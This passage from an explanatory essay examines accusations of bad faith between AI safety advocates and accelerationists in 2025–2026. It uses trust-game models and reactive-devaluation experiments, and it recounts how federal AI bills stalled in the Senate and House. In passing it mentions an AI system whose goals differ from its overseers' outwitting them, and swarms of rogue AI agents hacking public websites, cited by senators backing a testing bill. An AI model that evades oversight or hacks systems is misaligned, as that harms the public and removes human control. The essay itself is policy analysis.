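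The survey and the early record make it very unlikely that the labs invented the fear, but they don't show that every proposal the labs make is free of self-interest. Someone who has been afraid since 2013 could still prefer, among several rules that would reduce the danger, the one that suits his own company.

### Sincere people can still mislead

Karpf also rejects the idea that the warnings are just marketing. He thinks the insiders believe AI may end humanity, but he advises readers not to believe them. He argues that nearly the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement, an online community devoted to better reasoning, whose members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He regards them as ideologues and compares the movement's place in Silicon Valley to Scientology's in Hollywood.

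Karpf is right that shared beliefs are weaker evidence when people got them from each other. Ten witnesses to an accident count for less if they discussed it before talking to the police. But 1,580 conference researchers can't all be Rationalists, and Hinton and Bengio were well-known academic scientists long before they joined the campaign. Where a belief came from also doesn't show that it is false, so Karpf would still need to explain what is wrong with the argument that an AI system whose goals differ from its overseers' could outwit them.

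Karpf's warning about promises is more useful. He believes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company are each convinced that humanity's fate depends on their own firm getting there first. A person with that conviction can break a voluntary commitment with a clear conscience, because keeping it might let somebody worse win. A leader's sincerity about the danger is therefore weak evidence that their lab will honour an accord. Karpf adds that the insiders want industry to regulate itself, or at most want governments to adopt what industry leaders have agreed. Amodei's essay fits that description only partly, because he calls on governments to require other companies to admit outside evaluators, even if those companies don't agree.

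Karpf would use the insiders' warnings as one more argument for halting data centre construction, without treating the insiders as reliable allies. That is a sensible approach to supporters with mixed motives. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983, four decades before Andreessen borrowed it, to explain why sincere and self-interested people so often back the same rule. A bootlegger's support for a ban doesn't make the Baptist a fraud or alcohol harmless, but it is a good reason to read the rule carefully and check who pays for compliance and who decides which firms may enter the market.

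### The same tests for accelerationists

Many accelerationists also stand to gain from their position, since investors in AI companies prefer fewer rules. But plenty of people without an obvious stake agree with them.

Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposed regulation of other industries for decades before chatbots became a concern, so its position can be explained without AI industry money. Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams are among the commentators in Johnston's study of the September backlash who have no known industry ties.

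Some safety researchers share part of the accelerationists' worry. In a discussion of *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Richard Ngo wrote that people who want rules to prevent extinction hadn't thought much about how regulatory capture might make extinction more likely. He is very unlikely to have written this to protect an investor's returns.

Sacks's preference for lawsuits over approval also has supporters elsewhere. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so makers can owe compensation for harm even if they were not careless. Europe also has rules specific to AI, which Sacks would not want. When he objects to a regulator as a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long waits, he is predicting that models would queue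 for permission. A safety advocate can test that prediction against other licensing agencies without asking who pays Sacks.

The test of timing works well for Amodei but badly for Andreessen, who has made his living from technology since the 1990s and so has no earlier record of praising it without a financial stake. Opposing regulation also makes business sense for an investor, so a cynic in his place would do it just as a believer would. Like the warning in the example above, his opposition should hardly change anyone's mind about his sincerity.

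A better test is whether people's positions are consistent with the reasons they give. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an earlier essay in which Scott Alexander applied this test to the claim, made by many accelerationists, that safety rules would let China win. Alexander estimated that America has about ten times China's computing power and that safety rules would add at most 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. He estimated that export controls on chips matter far more, since they could leave America with anything from a 1.7-fold to a 30-fold advantage. Yet some of the people who oppose safety rules because of China also support selling it chips.

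These two positions would be strange to hold together if China were their main concern. It is fair to press them on this, but someone could honestly believe that selling chips keeps Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers, and that this is worth more than the lead it gives away. The combination is also not evidence of bad faith among accelerationists who oppose the sales.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues against asking the leading labs to pause, and his financial interest is in plain view. *Three Points on AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) opens with an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company, and a promise that his views are independent of it. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. He also thinks that safety work is expensive, so only firms with a lead and some market power can afford it, and that if they paused, rivals who took more risks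 would catch up. The sponsorship is a reason to check his reasoning, but Alexander, who considers the danger much greater, makes nearly the same argument about rivals.

### "Agree not to build it"

Sacks's suggestion that Anthropic and OpenAI agree not to build superintelligence asks them to show their sincerity by making a sacrifice. He implies that if they believed their own warnings, they would stop without first needing an antitrust waiver or an approval regime.

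The labs reply that one firm slowing down alone changes little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would do better if all stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that five labs are racing and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If one stops, the risk might fall to 9%, and if all five stop, to 2%. A lab's leaders could badly want the 2% and still refuse to sacrifice their company for a single percentage point. They also face pressure from investors and Washington. Axios reports that about a third of American wealth rests on shares tied to AI, and that policymakers fear a lone American slowdown would hand the lead to China.

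A firm's refusal to stop alone is therefore weak evidence of insincerity, as keeping a fortune was in the example. Sacks's test is also harder to pass than it looks. He thinks the firms can slow down without an antitrust waiver. If he is wrong, he is asking each firm to stop alone while opposing the waiver that would let them stop together.

Many safety advocates are not satisfied with the labs' reply either. They argue about what Alexander calls SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which holds that a worried lab should stop even if its rivals don't, and that its worried staff should resign. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a worldwide pause. If that proves impossible, he wants the labs that take safety seriously to keep their lead for as long as they can, then stop at the brink of superintelligence and use the months their lead gives them to make it safe.

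Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks public resignations clearly work to raise the alarm.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a middle course in which a lab announces that it has stopped research on making models more capable, moves the staff to safety work and products, and starts training again if nobody follows. The lab would give up much less than if it shut down, but an insincere lab would still be reluctant to do it. Irving warns that a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier to obtain than an unconditional one, because the lab has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals are responding.

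The effect of a lone pause is uncertain. *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a short story in the form of a news report, points out that companies withdraw their main products only under pressure, as Samsung did with a phone that caught fire and Merck with the painkiller Vioxx. A voluntary pause would therefore stand out. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* thought that a lone pause would not be credible without assurances and would favour the least responsible developers. That view is a guess about how competitors would behave.

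Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback plan amounts to open accelerationism. In both cases, people who consider themselves the good guys race ahead to be in charge when the technology becomes dangerous. He accepts that each side may sincerely think it is right. If he is correct, outsiders can't tell from a lab's conduct whether it intends to stop at the brink or to win, because it would behave the same way until then.

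Smaller sacrifices can provide evidence sooner. OpenAI has now matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Admitting evaluators is better evidence of good faith than an essay, since a lab with something to hide would rather keep them out, but its strength depends on whether they may publish their findings without the lab's permission. Altman has also said publicly that slower progress would be "well worth this cost". Legum, writing ten days after Coxon's resignation, saw no real indication that Anthropic was slowing its own development.

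### Who pays for each side

Both sides receive large sums from people with money in AI. Accusers on each side describe the other's donors as proof of bad faith.

| Group | Where the money comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | The fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic (Ough) | Makes grants, some of them to safety groups |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Partly Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic (Ough) | Makes grants, some of them to safety groups |
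| Public First and Public First Action | $1 million from Amodei, and millions from Anthropic to the affiliated non-profit (Sledge) | Campaigns for tighter rules than Leading the Future wants |
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president and the company's investors (Sledge) | Backs and opposes candidates |
| Innovation Council Action | Industry-affiliated, with links to the *All-In* podcast (Johnston) | Campaigns against AI regulation |

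Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks around Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. Anthropic barred Public First's non-profit from spending the company's donation on elections, but this restriction did not apply to Amodei's own gift to the super PAC network. How much the spending affected AI policy is a separate question from what it shows about the donors.

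Financial ties are weaker evidence of bad faith than accusers on either side suppose. The grant-makers Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic, so they have a reason to want it to prosper, and Parker Thayer bases his suspicion that the alarm about AI was organised on this. Moskovitz and Tallinn would answer that they invested to help steer a company that presented itself as more careful than OpenAI. Both were funding AI safety work before Anthropic was founded in 2021, which supports their account. They still have a stake in Anthropic's success, though, and a group that depends on their grants may be slow to criticise the company.

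OpenAI's position is harder to judge. The company has called for mandatory national safety requirements, while its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a network that wants looser rules than Public First does. Brockman may disagree with his colleagues, as Hedley's account of 2017 suggests, or he may want a federal standard that is mandatory but light. It is still reasonable to ask what kind of regulation OpenAI would fight for.

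Hidden money is better evidence of bad faith than disclosed money, because a speaker who conceals a sponsor may expect the audience to discount what he says if it knew. Decker named his sponsor in the first line. Johnston describes another opponent of regulation, Alliance for the Future, as a "dark-money" group, meaning one that doesn't reveal its donors. Secrecy doesn't prove bad faith, though, since an honest donor may fear harassment or a subpoena like the one Encode received for the names of its funders.

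## How can distrust of motives block an agreement that both sides would accept?

People decide whether to compromise partly based on what they expect the other side to do, so a false accusation of bad faith can stop a deal just as a true one can. Game theory and experiments help explain how, but the experiments mostly involved students and ordinary citizens, so applying their results to AI policy is an inference.

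### The trust game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd asked in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) when states that would both prefer to cooperate can convince each other of this. A simple version of his game-theory model fits the trade in which companies accept compulsory federal testing and safety advocates accept preemption of state laws. Each side can compromise or hold out, and neither is sure that the other would keep the bargain.

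A side gets R if both compromise, T if it holds out while the other compromises, P if both hold out, and S if it compromises while the other holds out. In this game a side is trustworthy if its R is greater than its T, meaning that it would rather both sides compromise than hold out while the other compromises.

Let p be the probability that the other side is trustworthy, and assume for now that a trustworthy side compromises and an untrustworthy one doesn't. Compromising then pays p × R + (1 − p) × S on average, and holding out pays p × T + (1 − p) × P. Compromising is the better choice when

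p > (P − S) ÷ ((P − S) + (R − T)).

A side loses P − S by compromising with a cheat and gains R − T by compromising with an honest partner. If R is 3, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, each difference is 1 and the threshold is one half. If being exploited is much worse, say −4, the threshold rises to five sixths (about 83%). Safety advocates would be in that position if California's law disappeared and the new federal regulator never received a budget.

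| Probability that the other side is trustworthy | Average payoff from holding out | From compromising, if S is 0 | From compromising, if S is −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Now suppose that each side is actually 80% likely to be trustworthy, but years of accusations have led each to put the other's chance at 40%. Even in the milder game, both hold out and each gets 1. There is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that both were trustworthy, in which case they have lost a deal that both would have kept, worth 3 to each.

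Accurate distrust can also block a deal. In the harsher game, two sides that correctly judge each other 80% likely to be acting in good faith will still refuse, because 80% is below the threshold for accepting.

Fear of extinction does not by itself rule out compromise, because the threshold depends on how much worse S (being cheated) is than P (the present course). A safety advocate who thinks the present course will probably end in disaster has little more to lose by being cheated. If P were −9 and S were −10, with R and T as before, the threshold would again be one half. Advocates have more reason for caution when a deal puts at risk something they already have, such as a state law.

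A trustworthy side will also hold out if it distrusts its opponent, so the assumption that a trustworthy side will compromise is too generous. Suppose somebody convinces the labs that safety advocates are 80% likely to be trustworthy, but the advocates still think the labs are 40% likely to be. The advocates will hold out, and labs that realise this should do the same. Both sides therefore have to change their minds, and each has to know that the other has done so. That is difficult if, as Lees and Cikara found, competing groups overestimate how badly the other side thinks of them. A public accusation can also do damage when nobody believes it, because the accused learns that the accuser will probably hold out.

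### Playing the game for money

Kydd later argued that trustworthy states can always overcome mistrust by starting with a smaller deal. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. Trustworthy players earned $1 if both compromised, 67 cents if they held out while the other compromised, 33 cents if both held out, and nothing if they compromised while the other held out. These are the milder game's payoffs at a third of a dollar per point. Untrustworthy players instead earned 67 cents if both compromised and $1 if they held out while the other compromised.

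The researchers assigned these roles at random and told each player the true chance that the partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Each pair then played two rounds. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of the full amounts to double, and the second round was always for the full amounts.

Kydd's theory predicts that pairs of trustworthy players will do best when the stakes of the first round are moderate. If the stakes are very low, an untrustworthy player will also compromise, in order to exploit the partner later. If the stakes are high, a trustworthy player won't risk compromising. At moderate stakes, compromising signals trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy player would rather exploit the partner at once.

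The players followed this pattern, but they cooperated far less than the theory predicts. Across all levels of trust, trustworthy pairs both compromised in the second round only a little over 40% of the time, even with the best first-round stakes. When the chance that the partner was trustworthy was two thirds, the best rate was 54%. When the chance was one third, 60% to 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even with medium first-round stakes.

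Some of this caution was sensible, since one third is below the threshold of one half. But trustworthy players also held out in 43.4% of the first rounds in which compromising would have earned them more. In one such condition, compromising in the first round earned 91 cents on average and holding out earned 65. The players who held out against their own interest guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who compromised.

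These students had no history with one another, had no reason to hate anybody and knew the true odds. Even under the best conditions, they missed about half of the available deals. People in the AI dispute have to guess the odds amid accusations. But they can talk, write contracts and meet again, whereas the students couldn't communicate at all.

### Reactive devaluation

Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev also featured in the best-known experiment on reactive devaluation, the tendency to value a proposal less because an opponent made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross 1995) describes the early studies, which the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger ran. Researchers asked American passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When they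 attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% of respondents thought it would favour the United States or treat both countries evenly. The share was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to Gorbachev.

In another study, Stanford students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The researchers described two partial plans, then told some students that the university was about to adopt the first and others that it was about to adopt the second. Students tended to think less of whichever plan they were told the university was about to adopt.

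Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, studied reactions to real peace plans from a violent conflict. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from Israel's own government. In a second study, both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

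That study also found that suspicion can divide a single camp. Jewish "hawks", who opposed concessions, thought a proposal attributed to their own then-dovish government was relatively bad for Israelis and good for Palestinians, while Jewish "doves" did not. Something similar could happen in the AI dispute if safety advocates who want a ban came to distrust any bill that more moderate advocates had negotiated.

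A proposal's appeal can depend on how the opponent responds to it as well as on who wrote it. Maoz (2006) found in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* that Israeli Jews rated a compromise offered by their own side more highly if the news reported that the Palestinians had rejected it than if it reported that they had accepted it. A negotiator can therefore lose supporters when the other side accepts an offer.

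Larger experiments have not always found reactive devaluation. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested for it in a foreign policy scenario, with some participants deciding alone and others in groups. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed those data and found no significant effect either among the 760 people who decided alone or in groups whose leader decided after hearing advisers. The early studies may have overstated the effect. Another possible reason is that a brief scenario doesn't arouse the feelings of people living through a conflict. If so, the AI camps' most committed members should show the effect more than the public does, but nobody has tested this.

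People can lose money by refusing a good offer from a rival. *Does Competition Really Bring Out the Worst?* (2014) reports a small experiment in which men accepted or rejected offers of money from their own group and from rival groups. During a competition between the groups, they rejected fairly generous offers from rivals more often and accepted stingy offers from their own side more often. This is close to turning down a deal that would benefit both parties, though the sums were small.

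People may also discount a proposal because of its author's unrelated beliefs. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) reports that participants were less willing to follow a speaker's economic advice if they disagreed with the speaker on a moral question. Agreement on the moral question gave the speaker little or no extra influence. The proposed explanation is that participants came to associate the advice with the speaker's group. By that logic, a conservative who dislikes effective altruists for their other opinions might reject a sensible rule on AI testing because effective altruists proposed it.

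Eschert and Simon (2019), in *Respect and political disagreement*, found that people who identified more strongly with one side of a contested issue rated the other side's arguments lower. When the researchers led participants in a second study to feel that the other side respected them as equals, the link was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the bias depends partly on how the two groups treat each other, though it doesn't prove that respect removed the bias.

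Reactive devaluation also raises the level of trust an agreement needs. Suppose a side values the bargain at 3 if a neutral body proposes it but at only 2.5 if an opponent does. R − T then falls from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold for accepting rises from one half to two thirds. A side that thinks its opponent is 60% likely to cooperate would accept the neutral body's proposal but refuse the same terms from the opponent. If devaluation lowers R to 2 or less, no amount of trust will make accepting the better choice.

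Marking down an opponent's proposal can be reasonable, however. An aide with an hour to judge a 200-page bill learns something from the fact that the labs' lawyers like it, because they may have found a loophole that she missed. The Stanford students could likewise have reasoned that the university would choose the plan that required less of it. The case for bias is stronger when someone who already understands the terms well changes her rating after learning who wrote them. But people may also interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposed them, and the third study by Maoz and colleagues explored how far they do. "Independent evaluators" could mean METR to one reader and a firm on the labs' payroll to another, and each might assume the worse meaning when an opponent writes the phrase.

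### How accusations feed on each other

Waytz and colleagues found only a correlation between suspicion and refusing to negotiate. Kennedy and Pronin's *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (2008) provides stronger evidence that suspicion causes conflict. People saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and this perception statistically accounted for how confrontationally people approached the disagreement. In an experiment, participants prompted to see an adversary as biased responded with more conflict, though the adversary had done nothing to deserve it.

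Kennedy and Pronin also found that the other side saw people who responded confrontationally as more biased and less worthy of cooperative gestures. They call the result a "bias-perception conflict spiral", in which each side's reaction to the other's supposed bias becomes fresh evidence of its own bias.

A spiral of this kind can push both sides' trust below the threshold in the trust game. Suppose each side starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that the other would keep a promise, and every hostile exchange lowers that estimate by 6 percentage points. After two exchanges, both estimates are at 48%, and both sides will refuse a bargain they would have accepted before, even though neither has learned anything about whether the other would keep a promise.

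Anger at an accusation of lying is weak evidence of guilt or innocence, because an honest person who is wrongly accused and a liar who is caught will both probably be furious. The quarrel between Sacks and Anthropic's defenders in October 2025 looks like a case of escalating hostility, but Sacks and Reid Hoffman were already political opponents, so the exchange may have revealed hostility that already existed.

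Kennedy and Pronin studied perceptions of bias, a milder charge than bad faith, since a biased person can be sincere. Accusations of bad faith might therefore produce more conflict, though no study has compared the two. Spirals of conflict can also end, as the agreement at Lake Tahoe showed.

### Losing the people in the middle

Some people have credibility with both sides, such as a former lab researcher who now works for a safety group, or a congressional aide who once worked in industry. They can tell each side how likely the other is to keep a promise, and propose ideas without an opponent's name on them. Ross's figures suggest this can be valuable, since attributing the arms plan to policy analysts recovered most of the support it lost under Gorbachev's name. In *Disagreement Spillovers*, too, the effect of moral disagreement was much weaker when the economic advice came from a different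 source.

Distrust makes it hard to hold a position between the camps. If one camp believes the other is lying, a member who defends the other side's honesty seems naive or corrupt. The opposing camp gives that person no credit either, because it still sees them as an enemy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI took a small risk of this kind when he criticised the company's subpoenas. Both sides have also criticised Anthropic, but it sells AI and lobbies for its own proposals, so they have better reasons to question it than they would a neutral mediator.

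There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. The nearest comes from the American policy debate about China. *Under Pressure*, a study of foreign policy professionals, reports its researchers' impression that one side of the debate was getting more attention and that moderate views were underrepresented in public. When the researchers spoke to people, they found a wide range of opinion, and their own views became more complex. Michael Cerny, one of the researchers, told The Wire China that everyone was using more confrontational language, which might make people seem to have "more confrontational views than they actually do".

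If moderates in the AI dispute fall silent in the same way, each camp will get a distorted sample of the other. Suppose that 60 of the 100 most prominent people in a camp would accept the trade and 40 would not. All 40 opponents say so in public, but only 15 of the 60 supporters do, because the rest fear their colleagues' reaction. An outsider who counts public statements concludes that about 27% of the camp would accept, when the true figure is 60%. If he will compromise only when he puts the probability of acceptance above one half, he will hold out. He is misled without anyone lying to him, because he assumes that the people who speak are typical of those who don't.

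Accusations of bad faith may silence moderates who could act as go-betweens. Researchers could check this by comparing what members of each camp say in public with what they say in an anonymous survey. Much milder private answers would support the idea. If the private answers were equally hostile, there would be few moderates to silence, and losing go-betweens would matter less than the disagreement itself.

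### Deadlock without any misjudgement

Two camps could refuse every compromise and constantly accuse each other even if they judged each other's motives perfectly. The simplest case is a real conflict of interest. In the trust game, a deal is worth having only if both sides value mutual cooperation (R) more than exploiting the other's cooperation (T). An investor who would happily take preemption and give no testing in return values T more, as does a campaigner who would take the testing and then go back to the states for stricter laws. If either side has that preference, the other is right to expect exploitation, and better information about motives will make a deal less likely.

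Honest people can also disagree about the risk. Suppose both sides trust each other completely, and both count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units and a year's delay for testing as a loss of 5. Safety advocates think testing would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, a gain of 20 units. Accelerationists think it would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.08%, a gain of 0.2 units, so they would refuse a deal that only required testing, even though they trust the advocates.

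Preemption might still make a bargain possible. If it gives accelerationists 6 units and takes 6 from safety advocates, the bargain leaves accelerationists 1.2 better off overall and advocates 9 better off. If it gives accelerationists only 3, accepting leaves them 1.8 worse off, so they would reject the bargain even without distrust.

Doubt that an agreement will last can also block it. A senator may believe the other side's negotiators and still doubt that their successors will keep the bargain, because one Congress can't stop the next from repealing a law and a president can leave an agency without a director. In the trust game she would set p low, just as if she thought the negotiators were lying.

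The parties are unreliable judges of which of these problems they have. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* (Chambers et al., 2006) found that partisans in the abortion debate and in politics more generally exaggerated how far their adversaries disagreed with them, most of all about the values at the centre of their own ideology. A safety advocate may therefore mistake a difference in forecasts for a conflict of values, and sincerely report that accelerationists don't care about human survival.

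What the parties do when circumstances change is better evidence, because each obstacle should respond to a different change.

| Why the deal fails | What should revive it |
|---|---|
| Each side wrongly expects the other to cheat | Accurate information about what the other side wants |
| Each side has good reason to fear being cheated | Terms that limit the damage, such as keeping state laws in force until a federal regulator is working |
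| People dislike whoever proposed it | The same text from a neutral author |
| The sides want incompatible things | A different trade, if one exists |
| The sides disagree about the risk | New evidence about the danger, or a concession large enough to compensate the sceptics |

Protective terms can make an agreement possible even when distrust is accurate. If keeping state laws in force for longer raised the payoff from being exploited from −4 to 0, each side would need to think the other only 50% likely to cooperate before signing, down from 83%. Two sides that correctly put that chance at 80% would then sign, but if they wrongly put it at 40%, they would still refuse without better information or stronger protection.

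## Did accusations of bad faith block AI agreements in 2025 and 2026?

An accusation of bad faith can accompany a failed negotiation without causing the failure. Bills, votes and statements to reporters show what people objected to, but explaining why a deal failed requires inference.

### The moratorium that 99 senators rejected

In the summer of 2025, Trump's tax bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), Microsoft and Meta made the ban their top priority, and Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, supported it. Anthropic irked White House officials by lobbying members of Congress against it, Albergotti reported that May in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025).

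Opposition to the ban crossed party lines. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, refused to vote for "the development of Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. But according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, she objected to Congress taking away the states' right to make their own laws. The governors agreed with the accelerationists about the value of AI but not about who should regulate it. According to CFO Dive, they told congressional leaders that they supported Trump's vision of American dominance in AI but wanted the ban removed.

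Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the ban. On Sunday 29 June he and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the ban, agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt state laws that protect children online or people's names, images and likenesses. By then the ban applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup (2025). But states would have had to prove that the exempted laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and Axios (2025) reports that critics attacked this clause. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and early on Tuesday senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

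Both sides questioned motives that weekend. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies" in a statement. Cruz said it kept the left from using AI regulation as a "backdoor" for its "woke social agenda". Cantwell also objected that the text would shield AI and social media companies from lawsuits and let the commerce secretary threaten states' broadband money. Anyone could check that by reading the clause, and it would be a good objection even if Cruz was sincere. Suspicion between the parties explains little about Blackburn's withdrawal, since she belonged to Cruz's party and had written the compromise with him.

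Distrust of the technology companies helped the ban's opponents win. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, celebrated with "This is how you take on big tech!" A bipartisan group of state legislators told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the ban had "further united us". It is easier to unite people against a measure than for one, because opponents don't have to agree on a replacement. The 99 votes to drop the ban also exaggerate the agreement, because the compromise had already collapsed and nearly all of the ban's supporters must have voted to drop it.

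The best-known accusation came after this defeat. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, five months after the company began lobbying against a measure he wanted. That policy conflict gave him a reason to look for a hidden motive.

### From momentum to standstill in the Senate

The most promising attempt at a federal law was the bill that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune negotiated in 2026. After they settled the text, the bill needed the support of Cruz's committee, 60 senators, Speaker Johnson's House and the president.

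The negotiators nearly had a text that summer. Newsquawk, a news service, relays a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold. Anthropic wanted the law to require companies to tell the public about the risks of their systems, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions. Someone judging Anthropic's motives could cite the first demand as a sign of good faith, because compulsory disclosure would burden the company, or the second as a sign of self-interest, because a weaker injunction power would protect it. Newsquawk adds that earlier AI bills had also stalled over enforcement after negotiators had agreed on the principle.

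At the end of July, Klobuchar promised that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). As of 21 July, only 33 days remained in the year on which both chambers would be at work (Duball 2026).

Coxon's resignation on 8 September seemed to give the bill a chance of passing. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who thought it was the only bill that could pass before 2027 and expected it to be introduced as early as the following week. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". Frontier labs and advocacy groups were both sending comments on the draft in the same week that Parker Thayer and others were describing the alarm as an organised operation.

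The momentum lasted about a day. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed over how far the law should go. Cruz had described the law's subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Cantwell, who was not part of the negotiations, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. She opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Her position depends on what the law would require, so a senator could hold it without doubting Cruz's sincerity.

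Senate Republican leader John Thune thought his bill was the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get any traction. His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't think any solution was close enough to get a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch on 15 September, a week after a widely read warning about AI.

Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that the labs could "self-police", and that a moratorium on developing AI would make America lose its edge over China. But the plan that Thune and Klobuchar were working on required companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them, and did not stop anyone from building AI. Johnson's reply did fit the most extreme opposing proposal, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence. In the study by Fischer and colleagues, Swiss organisations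 similarly exaggerated their disagreements, without necessarily thinking their opponents dishonest.

By 16 September the window for passing anything before the midterm elections had "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but he had already signalled that the House would not act before leaving for six weeks. At the end of the month, when Everett and Gold reported the standstill, Cruz said he was frustrated that his committee could consider the bill only in the *lame duck*, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, because there was no bipartisan agreement on it yet.

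Trump's part is harder to separate from suspicion. In posts that month, he called the danger a hoax and asked why any industry would want ruinous regulation, which is an accusation about motives. But he also argued that the government already had strong criminal and regulatory powers over the companies, that China would do nothing to hold AI back, and that AI and data centres would drive more economic growth than oil or the internet. If he believed all of that, he would probably oppose strict rules even if he thought Amodei was sincere. He didn't oppose every AI law, since in July he had met Republican senators who were trying to pass a package of AI measures.

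### Agreements that one senator could stop

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, agreed on a bill to create an Energy Department programme that would test advanced AI and assess dangers such as loss of control. In mid-September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

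That sentence expresses distrust of the labs, and the distrust makes the bill more attractive. If two senators don't believe what companies report about their own models, they can agree that someone else should run the tests without deciding whether the companies are lying. Hawley also described the bill modestly, as a way to put "a little more process" around testing that the administration was already doing informally.

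The bill still lacked floor time. Senators can pass a bill without it by *unanimous consent*, but a single objection blocks this. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 1 October 2026) describes how one objection stopped a bill by the Democrat Mark Warner. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate. This is a rough test of reactive devaluation, because if Republicans had been rejecting proposals because Warner made them, they should have objected to all three. His AI bill seems to have failed because of its subject, although dislike of AI safety campaigners could be part of that.

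Even friendly proposals faced the same obstacle. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He considered a broader AI bill "impossible" before the election. A House bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of models. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

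### Pacing the frontier and antitrust law

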